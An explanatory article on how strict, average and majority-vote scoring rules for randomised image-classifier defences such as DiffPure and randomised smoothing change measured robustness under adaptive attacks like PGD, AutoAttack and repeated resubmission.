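# Strict and majority-vote scoring of defences against adaptive attacks

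## How a defended classifier is attacked and tested

Strict scoring and majority-vote scoring are two rules for turning repeated runs of a randomised classifier into a single robustness figure. Many defences of image classifiers add random noise somewhere between the input and the answer, so the same manipulated picture can get the wrong label on one run and the right label on the next. The strict rule counts a picture as lost if any run gives the wrong label, while the majority rule counts it as lost only if the most common label is wrong. The two rules can therefore give very different figures for the same defence under the same attack.

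Researchers developed the testing practice behind both rules for classifiers that use no randomness. A classifier, now usually a neural network, takes an input, computes a score for each label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers mostly test on two collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in a thousand. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that a defended classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack.

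### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition: for a classifier f and an input x with true label y, it is an input x′ that is close to x under some measure of distance and for which f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack must also produce one particular wrong label. Papers that propose defences normally report results for untargeted attacks, because a model that withstands these also withstands targeted ones.

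The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. An ordinary image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of the whole numbers at once, each by up to 8, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. A change of 8 is about 3 per cent of the full range, and the picture looks the same to a person.

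The other common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker make large changes in a few places or small changes in many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8.

The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker may do and know. In a black-box model, the attacker knows nothing about the classifier's internals. In a white-box model, the standard one for testing defences, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the attacker of a randomised defence knows the distribution of the randomness but not the values that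 will be drawn at test time. The paper also argues against capping the attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust if producing an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

A white-box attacker can compute how each pixel value affects the network's error. The standard attack using this information is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used PGD in adversarial training, a defence that trains the network on attacked images.

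1. Choose a loss L, a number that rises as the network's answer moves away from the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label.
2. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value this gives the direction that raises the loss.
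4. Move every value by a small step α in that direction, for instance by 2/255.
5. Project: pull back to the edge of the budget any value that has left it. The red value that began at 100 and has reached 110 goes back to 108.
6. Repeat from step 3, anywhere from ten times to several thousand.

In one line, for the ℓ∞ norm:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign( ∇L(f(xᵢ), y) ) )

(The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer.)

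When PGD fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. Accuracy measured by attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack may lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many poor searches to PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to move in. On one published model, dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again.

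Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds, so AutoAttack already applies a worst-case rule across attacks, though not across repeated runs of the defence. On 49 deterministic models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reported that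 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible.

### Adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks cannot account for the peculiarities of every defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model.

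Athalye and colleagues made the case for adaptive attacks by testing defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Of nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Many adversarial examples still existed, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them because some operation had no usable derivative, the computation was random, or the computation was so long that the gradient exploded or vanished. One such defence, thermometer encoding, rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. It had kept 50 per cent accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255) in its original evaluation. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to zero. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

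They also listed five warning signs of obfuscation, among them random search finding adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Researchers proposing later defences began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that gradients were not obfuscated. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, a 2022 paper on defences that inject random noise, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected that the five signs do not cover every case, so their absence is not proof.

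By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from the main conferences, almost all of which had been evaluated this way, and got past all of them with existing techniques. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, but they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. Accuracy fell to that of a baseline model for most of the defences, but not always to zero. Their main conclusion was that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which is a good reason to treat Croce and Hein's test as a minimal one, as they themselves describe it.

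### Why defenders add randomness

PGD needs the gradient of the function under attack. If that function changes on every run, a gradient computed on one run is for a different function from the one used on the next. Many people therefore believe that randomness makes adversarial inputs harder to find. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this belief by rerunning attacks on five older published defences, including one that resizes the image at random and pads it with a random border. The attacks made no allowance for the randomness beyond retuning the number and size of the steps, and they succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of inputs. These defences use so little randomness that PGD averages it out over its many steps, without being designed to. Two methods that use more randomness have since become the usual test cases.

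Diffusion purification is the first of them. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It relies on a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time. DiffPure first mixes the incoming image xₐ with Gaussian noise ε:

x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

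Here t\* sets the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, so enough noise will hide the attacker's changes. Too much noise also destroys the content of the picture, and accuracy on clean images drops steadily as t\* rises. The process is random both when noise is added and at each step of its removal, so purifying the same image twice gives two slightly different results and sometimes two different labels.

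Randomised smoothing uses noise in another way. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs them all through a base classifier and takes a vote. If the leading label is not clearly ahead on a statistical test, the procedure abstains. With 100 copies of each ImageNet picture it abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary images, and with 10,000 copies on 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the base classifier gives the leading label with probability p_A under noise, and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no change of ℓ2 length below

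R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the outcome of an ideal vote over unlimited copies, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The guarantee says much less about the 8/255 budget: moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, far outside that radius. With a finite number of copies there is also a gap that an attacker can use even inside the radius, by pushing the vote so close to a tie that the procedure keeps abstaining.

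Against defences with this much noise, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker computes gradients on m independent draws (runs of the defence with fresh randomness) at the same image and steps along their average, instead of following the gradient from a single draw. This works because the gradient of an expected loss equals the expected gradient, which an average over draws approximates. Athalye and colleagues found ten draws enough for a defence that switches off neurons at random. Croce and Hein used 20, as did Nie and colleagues. Computation grows in proportion to the number of draws, so 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws each take 4,000 gradient computations per image. EOT raises the average loss over the randomness, but scoring rules are not always based on that average.

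The measured robustness of a randomised defence depends heavily on how well the attack handles the randomness. Under AutoAttack with EOT, Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 70.6 per cent for DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Robust accuracy fell to 39.9 per cent when they replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version of the same process, and they suggested that the loss of randomness explained the drop. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later attacked DiffPure using a better method of computing gradients and found 63.6 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 46.8 per cent under plain PGD with EOT. The loss of randomness may therefore explain part of the drop that Nie and colleagues saw, but some of the apparent benefit of randomness probably came from the difficulty of attacking a randomised defence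 with AutoAttack.

### The failure probability

A deterministic classifier gives an adversarial input the same label every time, and one run settles whether the attack worked. A randomised defence gives it a failure probability p, the chance that a single draw returns a wrong label:

p = P( f_r(x′) ≠ y )

where r stands for the randomness of the draw. A strong attack raises p, but it need not bring it to 1, and even a poor one may leave it above 0.

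Evaluators have scored randomised defences in different ways. Croce and Hein reported the mean of five runs. Gao and colleagues describe classifiers that combine several runs by majority vote before answering. Athalye and colleagues tried a rule that strongly favours the defender, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong ten times out of ten. Against a defence that switches off neurons, they reported accuracy of 0 per cent on the ordinary count and "below 10%" on the ten-out-of-ten count. Whether an attack counts as fooling the classifier on a given image can therefore depend on the rule the evaluator chooses. If the classifier has a 0.3 probability of getting an attacked image wrong on each run, the image will nearly always count as correct under the ten-out-of-ten rule and nearly always count as an error if one wrong answer in ten is enough, while averaging the runs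 counts it as about three tenths of an error.

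## The scoring rules and how they can reverse a ranking

Running a randomised defence N times on each of S adversarial inputs gives a table with S rows and N columns. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if draw i gives input j a wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one. Because the defence is randomised, a row can contain both 0s and 1s, and the scoring rules differ in how much credit they give for such a row.

### The four scores

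The single-draw score is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly when each is run through the defence once. Most early evaluations of diffusion purification used it. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) objects that a single draw gives a poor estimate of how often the defence would get a given image wrong.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, a paper that introduced an attack on purification defences, reported two figures from N = 10 draws instead. The average score, which they call Avg.Rob, is the share of zeros in the whole table:

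Average = 1 − (1/NS) · Σⱼ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

The strict score, their Wor.Rob (for worst-case robustness), gives credit for an input only if its row has no ones at all:

Strict = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

Kassis and colleagues added the majority-vote score, MV.Rob. It needs the labels themselves as well as whether they were wrong. If K draws on input j return the labels c₁ⱼ to c_Kⱼ, and yⱼ is the true label, then

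Majority = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ 1[ mode(c₁ⱼ, …, c_Kⱼ) ≠ yⱼ ]

where the mode is the most common label and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can compute all of these scores from the same draws, in which case K = N.

A strict score also depends on which images the evaluator tests. An iterative attack such as PGD produces many intermediate images before it stops. Wang and colleagues test the image at every step with N fresh draws and keep the lowest robustness found at any step. An image with a 1 per cent chance of failure on each draw throughout the attack would pass one test of ten draws about nine times out of ten, but it would almost certainly fail at least one of a hundred such tests. A strict score "with N = 10" may therefore rest on a thousand draws per image. Kassis and colleagues attribute to Liu and colleagues a protocol that uses 20 draws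 on the final image alone, which is a weaker test than ten draws at every step. The formulas below assume one fixed adversarial version of each test image.

### The scores in terms of the failure probability

If the draws are independent and input j has failure probability pⱼ, each score has a simple expected value. For the average score it is the mean of 1 − pⱼ over the inputs. The single-draw score has the same expected value but varies more from one evaluation to the next. An input survives the strict rule only if N draws in a row are correct, so the expected strict score is the mean of

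(1 − pⱼ)^N

For the majority-vote score, take two classes and an odd number of votes, so that there are no ties. The vote goes the right way if fewer than half of the draws fail, which happens with probability

Σₖ C(K, k) · pⱼᵏ · (1 − pⱼ)^(K−k), for k from 0 to (K − 1)/2

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the K draws fail. As K grows, this probability tends to 1 if pⱼ is below one half and to 0 if it is above. With enough votes, the majority-vote score is simply the share of inputs with p below one half. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes the same effect in experiments on purification. With more draws per decision, inputs that most draws got right became more reliably right, and inputs that most draws got wrong became more reliably wrong.

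The strict score can never exceed the majority-vote score on the same draws, because an input whose draws are all correct is also correct by majority vote. It can never exceed the average score either, because such an input also earns full credit in the average. Either order can reverse when the scores come from different experiments. Kassis and colleagues found that some of their majority-vote scores were lower than strict scores in *DiffHammer*, and they attribute this to differences in how gradients were computed for the attack in the two papers.

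The average and majority-vote scores have no fixed order. An input with p = 0.4 earns 60 per cent credit in the average and nearly full credit from a large vote, while one with p = 0.6 earns 40 per cent and nearly nothing. There are limits to how far apart the two scores can be. With two classes and an odd number of draws, an input that wins its vote has more than half of its draws right, and an input that loses has fewer than half right. It follows that if a is the average score and m the majority-vote score,

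2a − 1 ≤ m ≤ 2a

An average of 90 per cent guarantees a majority-vote score of at least 80 per cent, but an average of 60 per cent guarantees only 20 per cent and allows a score as high as 100 per cent.

The same average score is also compatible with a wide range of strict scores. If the expected average is a, the expected strict score over N draws lies between a^N and a. It is lowest when every input has the same failure probability, and highest when every input either always fails or never does. Wang and colleagues report that DiffPure had an average score of 90.98 per cent and a strict score of 76.56 per cent over ten draws on CIFAR-10 images with no attack. If every image had the same failure probability, the strict score would have been about 39 per cent, so the mistakes must fall mostly on a minority of the images.

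Kassis and colleagues consider the average score unreliable because a few fragile inputs can dominate it. This seems overstated, since an input that always fails lowers the average by 1/S, exactly as much as it lowers the other scores. Their better argument is that the average does not distinguish the failures of single draws from the robustness of inputs. An average of 60 per cent may mean that 40 of 100 inputs always fail, or that all 100 fail 40 per cent of the time.

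### Defences that change places

Consider a defence A with p = 0.1 on every input. A second defence, B, never fails on 60 per cent of inputs and always fails on the other 40 per cent. Defence C has p = 0.45 on every input. With two classes and 11 draws, their expected scores are:

| Defence | Average | Strict | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: p = 0.1 on all inputs | 90% | 31.4% | 99.97% |
| B: p = 0 on 60%, p = 1 on 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
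| C: p = 0.45 on all inputs | 55% | 0.14% | 63.3% |

The defences and the attack are the same in every column, but the ranking changes with the scoring rule. A has the highest average score, followed by B. B has the highest strict score, nearly twice that of A. Under majority voting, A is almost perfect, and C, which was last on the other two scores, moves ahead of B.

The ranking can also depend on the number of draws. B scores 60 per cent however many draws are used, because each input always gives the same result. A's strict score is 65.6 per cent with four draws, which beats B, but falls to 59.0 per cent with five and about 0.5 per cent with 50, although its failure probability on each draw is still 0.1. C's majority-vote score rises with the number of votes, from 63.3 per cent with 11 to about 84 per cent with 101 and 99.9 per cent with 1,001.

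A strict or majority-vote score is therefore incomplete without its number of draws. The average score does not have this problem, because extra draws make it more precise without changing its expected value.

The scoring rule also determines which improvements to a defence raise its score most. Under the average score, lowering p by 0.1 adds the same amount on every input. Under the strict score with 11 draws, lowering p from 0.1 to 0 raises an input's expected credit from 31 per cent to 100, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 adds practically nothing. A defender who wants a high strict score therefore gains most from working on inputs that are already nearly safe. Under the majority rule, the gain comes from getting p below one half. When the vote is taken over many draws, lowering p from 0.55 to 0.45 turns a near-certain loss into a near-certain win, and any further reduction, even to zero,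 adds almost nothing.

### Plurality, ties and averaged outputs

With more than two classes, the most common label need not have a majority. Suppose that ten draws give the true label four votes and two wrong labels three votes each. The majority-vote formula takes the mode, so it counts the input as correct. A rule that required more than half of the votes would count the input as lost. The average score would give it 40 per cent credit and the strict score none.

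Kassis and colleagues use the mode in their formula but explain in the text that an attacker must make more than half of the draws wrong. This is necessary to outvote the true label but not always sufficient, as the example shows. On the same draws, a score that requires more than half of them to be correct cannot be higher than the plurality score.

The difference can be large when there are many classes. The true label wins a large plurality vote if it is more probable than each wrong label taken separately. Suppose an attacked CIFAR-10 image gets its true label on 15 per cent of draws, and the other 85 per cent are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Each wrong label gets about 9.4 per cent, so a large enough vote will return the true label, and the image counts as robust even though p = 0.85. If the attack sends all the failures to a single wrong label instead, that label wins.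 The condition "p below one half" is therefore exact for two classes, or when all failures go to one wrong label.

Majority voting needs a rule for ties, because a five–five split has no single most common label. If p is 0.5 and all failures go to one label, ten draws produce a tie almost a quarter of the time. Kassis and colleagues used ten draws for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet in their main comparisons. Both numbers are even, so votes split between two labels can tie. A program that returns the first label with the highest count settles every tie by class order, which has nothing to do with robustness. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used only odd numbers of voting networks, from 1 to 127, to make ties less likely. An odd number prevents ties when there are only two classes, but with three or more,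 11 votes can still split five, five and one.

A defence can also combine its draws without a vote. Gao and colleagues describe averaging the network's raw scores for each label, called logits. Unlike a vote, this average takes into account how strongly each draw favours its label. Suppose there are two classes and eight of 11 draws favour the true label by a margin of 1, while the other three favour the wrong label by a margin of 10. The true label wins the vote by eight to three, but the wrong label wins on averaged logits because its margins total 30 against 8. The failure probability p is therefore not enough to predict the result for averaged logits. An evaluator who scores such a defence by counting votes is testing a different classifier from the one in use.

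Gao and colleagues also define a rule called "match all", which returns a label only if all n draws agree and otherwise rejects the input. The strict score also requires unanimity, but it counts an input as lost if even one draw fails, whereas an attack succeeds under match all only if every draw gives the same wrong label. Suppose that p is 0.3, that every failure gives the same wrong label and that there are 11 draws. The attack then succeeds with a probability of about 98 per cent under the strict score and about two in a million under match all, although match all rejects nearly all such inputs. Gao and colleagues did not use match all in their experiments because the draws often disagree even on unattacked images.

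### Counting failures up to a threshold

The strict and majority rules each fix the number of failures at which an input counts as lost. Potdevin and colleagues made this number adjustable. They considered a classifier installed on many devices, such as phones or self-driving cars, with a different random seed for each installation. Their robustness metric is the share of adversarial inputs that cause the attacker's intended mistake on at least ⌊q·n⌋ of n installations, where q is a fraction between 0 and 1 and the brackets mean rounding down. The metric measures the attacker's success, so a lower value is better for the defender. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score comparable with the other scores.

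With q = 1/n, the attacker needs to fool only one installation, which is the strict rule. With q = 1, the attacker must fool all of them, as in the ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues tried. Setting q = 1/2 gives roughly the majority rule, but rounding the threshold down makes it slightly harsher on the defence. With 11 installations, the threshold is five failures, so an input counts as lost even if the other six are right and would win a vote. With an even number of installations, an exact tie counts as a win for the attacker.

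With N draws, an input can be counted as lost after one failure, after two failures, and so on up to N, and each threshold gives a separate score. The average score is the mean of these N scores, because an input with F failures is lost under exactly F of the N rules. The strict score is the lowest of them because it has the lowest threshold. The majority-vote score for two classes uses a threshold in the middle, so it can be above or below the average score.

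Potdevin and colleagues tested values of q from 0.5 to 1 with up to 128 installations, but did not test the strict setting. They chose high values because these correspond to the greatest damage an attacker could cause. The share of inputs that fooled most or all installations fell clearly as n grew, and they took this as a sign that randomness helps.

For q = 1, the fall is largely due to the rule. The expected share is the mean of pⁿ, which shrinks as n grows unless every input has p = 0 or p = 1. If the attacker needed to fool only one installation, the expected share would be the mean of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the attacker's success in the same experiment would rise with n. Potdevin and colleagues also made their adversarial images against the undefended network, so the results are weak evidence about adaptive attacks. Their threshold is still useful for describing an attacker who needs to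 fool a given part of a fleet.

### Several attacks on one deterministic defence

A deterministic defence has no mixed rows when an evaluator repeats the same attack, but it can have them when the evaluator uses several different attacks. PGD may fail on an image where Square Attack succeeds, and the reverse may happen on another image. The evaluator then has a table with one column per attack and needs a rule to combine the columns.

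Suppose three attacks each break 20 of 100 images, and no two of them break the same image. Robust accuracy is 80 per cent under each attack, so the mean is also 80 per cent. The per-sample worst case counts an image as lost if any attack breaks it, which gives 40 per cent. A majority vote counts an image as lost only if at least two of the three attacks break it, which gives 100 per cent, even though an attacker who can use all three attacks can break 60 images.

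Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for testing defences, argued for scoring by the per-sample worst case and called this attack bundling. At the time, many papers listed the error rate under each attack and used the highest as their summary. That amounts to assuming that the attacker must use the same attack on every image. In the example with 100 images, that summary would give an accuracy of 80 per cent, although the attacker can reduce accuracy to 40 per cent. Goodfellow shows that the gap can approach 100 percentage points. If there are n images and n attacks, and each attack breaks a different image, the error rate under each attack is 1/n. This rate tends to zero as n grows, although an attacker who picks the right attack for each image succeeds every time.

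*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, likewise recommends finding the most successful attack for each example before averaging over the test set. It adds that results for individual images help reveal obfuscated gradients, since a gradient-free attack should rarely succeed on images where gradient attacks fail.

Croce and Hein's results with AutoAttack, which uses the per-sample rule, show how much the choice of rule can matter. One defence they tested replaces part of the network with a function that passes on only the largest values in each layer. Its robust accuracy was 39.99 and 32.34 per cent under the two versions of PGD and 20.44 per cent under Square Attack, while FAB had no effect and left it at its clean accuracy of 79.28 per cent. The mean of the four is 43.0 per cent, but the per-sample worst case is 18.50 per cent. Square Attack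 lowered accuracy more than any of the three gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of obfuscated gradients.

An evaluator can also inflate a mean over attacks by adding attacks that do not work, whereas adding an attack can only lower the per-sample worst case or leave it unchanged. The worst case may still be too high if the attacks are similar, because they will tend to fail on the same images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of two common attacks that differ only in whether they begin with a random step, and advises using a different kind of attack instead of running both. Goodfellow points out that repeating one attack from several random starting points and counting any success also follows the per-sample rule.

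For most of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, the per-sample rule gave nearly the same result as the strongest single attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Engstrom and colleagues, for example, the strongest single attack left 49.32 per cent of images correctly classified, and the four attacks together left 49.25 per cent. The attacks had mostly broken the same images, which researchers can know only after comparing the results image by image.

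### Several kinds of perturbation

Evaluators face a similar choice when they test more than one kind of change to an image, such as an ℓ∞ perturbation, an ℓ2 perturbation and a small rotation. They can report average accuracy, which is the mean of the robust accuracies under each kind of change, or union accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right under all of them. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies, or therefore their average.

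These measures can also reverse a ranking. If one defence keeps 60 per cent accuracy under each of the two norm-bounded perturbations and none under rotation, its average is 40 per cent and its union accuracy is zero. Another might correctly classify the same 35 images out of 100 under all three. Its average and union accuracy would both be 35 per cent, so it would rank below the first defence on the average and above it on union accuracy. The average is suitable when the perturbations occur in known proportions and nobody chooses them. An attacker who can choose among them will always use rotation against the first defence.

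Published benchmarks suggest that this gap also occurs outside invented examples, although the evidence here is second-hand. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature on robustness testing, reports that Dai and colleagues benchmarked nine families of attack and found gains in average accuracy alongside worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

### Attacks and draws together

Scoring a randomised defence against several attacks takes two rules, one for combining results across attacks and one for combining results across the defence's random draws. The rules can differ because the attacker chooses the attack but not the draw. Against a deterministic defence, a white-box attacker can try every method on a private copy and submit only an image that has already worked. A randomised defence makes a new random draw when the attacker submits the image, so an image that worked on the private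 copy may fail. Goodfellow therefore suggested choosing the image that does best on average over m runs of the model.

Croce and Hein scored randomised defences by taking, for each image, the attack that did better on average over five runs, so their figure is a worst case over attacks and an average over draws. If pₐ is the failure probability under attack a, the expected score for an image is 1 minus the largest pₐ. If two attacks each reach p = 0.3 on every image, the score is 70 per cent. An evaluator who drew five times under each attack and counted any failure among the ten draws would report 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 per cent.

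Two versions of PGD reduced the accuracy of one randomised defence with adversarial training to 30.1 and 31.9 per cent, and choosing the stronger version for each image reduced it to 26.3 per cent. Some of that further drop may be chance if the same five runs were used both to choose the attack and to score it, since the better of two noisy averages tends to overstate an attack's strength. The rest comes from a choice that an attacker could make in advance. A worst case over draws also assumes that the attacker can choose the draw, but an attacker who submits an image once gets a single draw and can't control which one.

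## Strict scoring and the attacker who tries again

If a system accepts the same image more than once, an attacker can keep sending it until a draw fails. This is called resubmission, and it is the main argument for strict scoring. Wang and colleagues give the example of logging in, where an impostor needs to succeed only once, even after many failed attempts.

If every try gets a fresh, independent draw, a defence with failure probability p on an image holds through M tries with probability

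(1 − p)^M

This matches the strict rule with N = M, so a strict score estimates the share of images that survive an attacker with that many tries. The probability falls quickly even when p is small:

| Failure probability p | Tries for a 50% chance of success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |

Resubmission matters only for images that fail on some draws and not others, so its practical effect depends on how many such images there are. Wang and colleagues attacked three purification defences at 8/255 and made ten draws per image. Depending on the defence, between 32.6 and 46.3 per cent of images gave mixed results, with the highest share for DiffPure.

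### The nag factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) define a threat model in which an attacker, or a group of attackers, sends one input repeatedly and needs at least one wrong answer. They call it the nag factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradients or optimisation and sees only the returned label. This threat model fits settings where queries take few resources and carry little risk, and fooling the classifier brings a large reward.

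They tested the idea on randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the base classifier, shuffled the resulting labels and split them into groups of n. The most common label in each group counted as one decision of the smoothed classifier. With n = 100, a value taken from the original work on smoothing, each image has 1,000 decisions, and the share of correct ones estimates 1 − p. Raising that share to the power M and averaging over the images gives the accuracy that remains after M tries.

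For comparison, they built a version with a fixed random seed, which adds the same noise for every decision. Each image is then always classified correctly or always misclassified, so accuracy stays the same however often the attacker tries. The randomised version's accuracy fell as the number of tries increased, and it was lower than the fixed-seed version's at every n they tested, including 100.

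The graphs are labelled "robust accuracy", but the test images were unaltered, so the experiment measures how long a smoothed classifier can go without making a mistake on ordinary images. It is good evidence that a randomised classifier becomes more likely to make at least one mistake the more times it is run. It is weaker evidence about which version a defender should choose when the attacker can also change the image.

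### Whether randomness only hurts

Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenders avoid randomness whenever possible. Their argument starts from an inequality. If q is the accuracy of the fixed-seed version on an image, then

(1 − p)^M ≤ q

The inequality holds only on average over seeds, not for every input as they present it. Once the seed is fixed, q is either 0 or 1. Suppose p = 0.1 for some image. One seed in ten produces noise that fails on it, and a defender who fixes such a seed will get that image wrong every time, whereas the randomised version would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten tries. Over all seeds, the fixed version gets the image right 90 per cent of the time, so the inequality holds comfortably on average.

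It also assumes that the attacker chooses the image without knowing the seed. A white-box attacker who knows the seed can search for an image that fools the defence under exactly that noise. If the attacker has only one submission, fresh noise is on average at least as safe as a fixed seed that the attacker knows. An image that fools the defence with probability p under fresh noise also fools it under a fraction p of the possible fixed seeds, and for the remaining seeds the attacker can search for a different image. Further submissions help the attacker only against fresh noise, so whether fresh noise or a fixed seed is safer depends on both M and the defence.

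Lucas and colleagues then used PGD to attack fixed-seed and randomised versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each decision used about five noisy copies. Robustness was also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, a network that scores how well an image fits the training data. But for DiffPure, the randomised version had 88 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for the fixed-seed version. Alternating between two seeds gave 83 per cent, and cycling through three gave the same result as full randomness.

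DiffPure's drop of 21 percentage points is hard to reconcile with their claim that making a defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness. They stress that the fixed-seed version keeps about three quarters of the original figure, and credit most of DiffPure's robustness to the denoising. They may be right about the denoising, but fresh noise clearly made this attack less effective.

A better attack might remove much of that benefit. The 88 per cent figure is well above what Nie and colleagues and Lee and Kim measured for DiffPure using EOT, which suggests that the attack coped badly with the randomness. The result with three seeds suggests the same. An attacker who knows all three can compute the gradient under each at every step and follow the exact average, but Lucas and colleagues do not report doing so. Because the seeds are used in turn, an attacker whose image fools the defence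 under only one of them also needs at most three submissions.

The 21-point gap also doesn't account for an attacker resubmitting the same image. If the 88 per cent is an average over draws and every image has the same failure probability, the randomised version's accuracy falls to 68 per cent after three tries and to 60 per cent after four, the latter being lower than the fixed-seed version's accuracy. If the failures all fall on the same 12 per cent of images, accuracy stays at 88 per cent for any number of tries. We can't tell from the 88 per cent figure alone which case is closer to the truth.

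### Attackers who know the noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, made a fairer comparison, because their ordinary attack used EOT with ten draws per step. They tested a purification defence similar to DiffPure on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and varied what the attacker knew about the noise:

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
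|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added to the image at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

An attacker who knows all the noise faces a deterministic classifier, as does one who learns the seed a defender has fixed. Liu and colleagues conclude that purification relies mainly on randomness and is poor at removing adversarial changes. Lucas and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about DiffPure, but the results of Liu and colleagues are stronger evidence about this type of defence. However, more EOT draws would probably lower the 47.27 per cent, so part of the 30-point gap may still reflect the difficulty of the attack.

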